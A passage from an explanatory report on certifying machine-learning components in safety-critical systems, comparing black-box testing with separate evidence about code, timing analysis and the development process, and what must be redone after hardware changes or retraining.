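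- **Resource sharing.** Another program may use the same memory or processor in service but not in the test. In the multi-core experiments of Aït-Aïssa and colleagues, one layer took more than three times as long when four cores read data at once.
- **Rare timing.** A particular combination of interrupts and cache contents may occur only when other equipment is active. The longest time measured in a test would then be no guide to the longest time in service.

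Code review, static analysis, memory protection and a WCET bound can rule out many of these faults without reproducing them. Even Durand and colleagues require a software development process that matches the assurance level, in addition to testing. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for performance evidence during training, after training and on the executable version, along with evidence about how developers implemented it. They don't specify how much evidence would be sufficient.

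The two approaches also differ in how much work a team must repeat after a change. If the manufacturer replaces the processor, a team that relies only on black-box testing has to repeat all 10,000 labelled approaches. A team with separate evidence can keep its results for the trained model, repeat the timing analysis and compare the outputs on unlabelled recordings. After retraining, both teams need new labelled tests, but the second can keep most of its evidence about the code.
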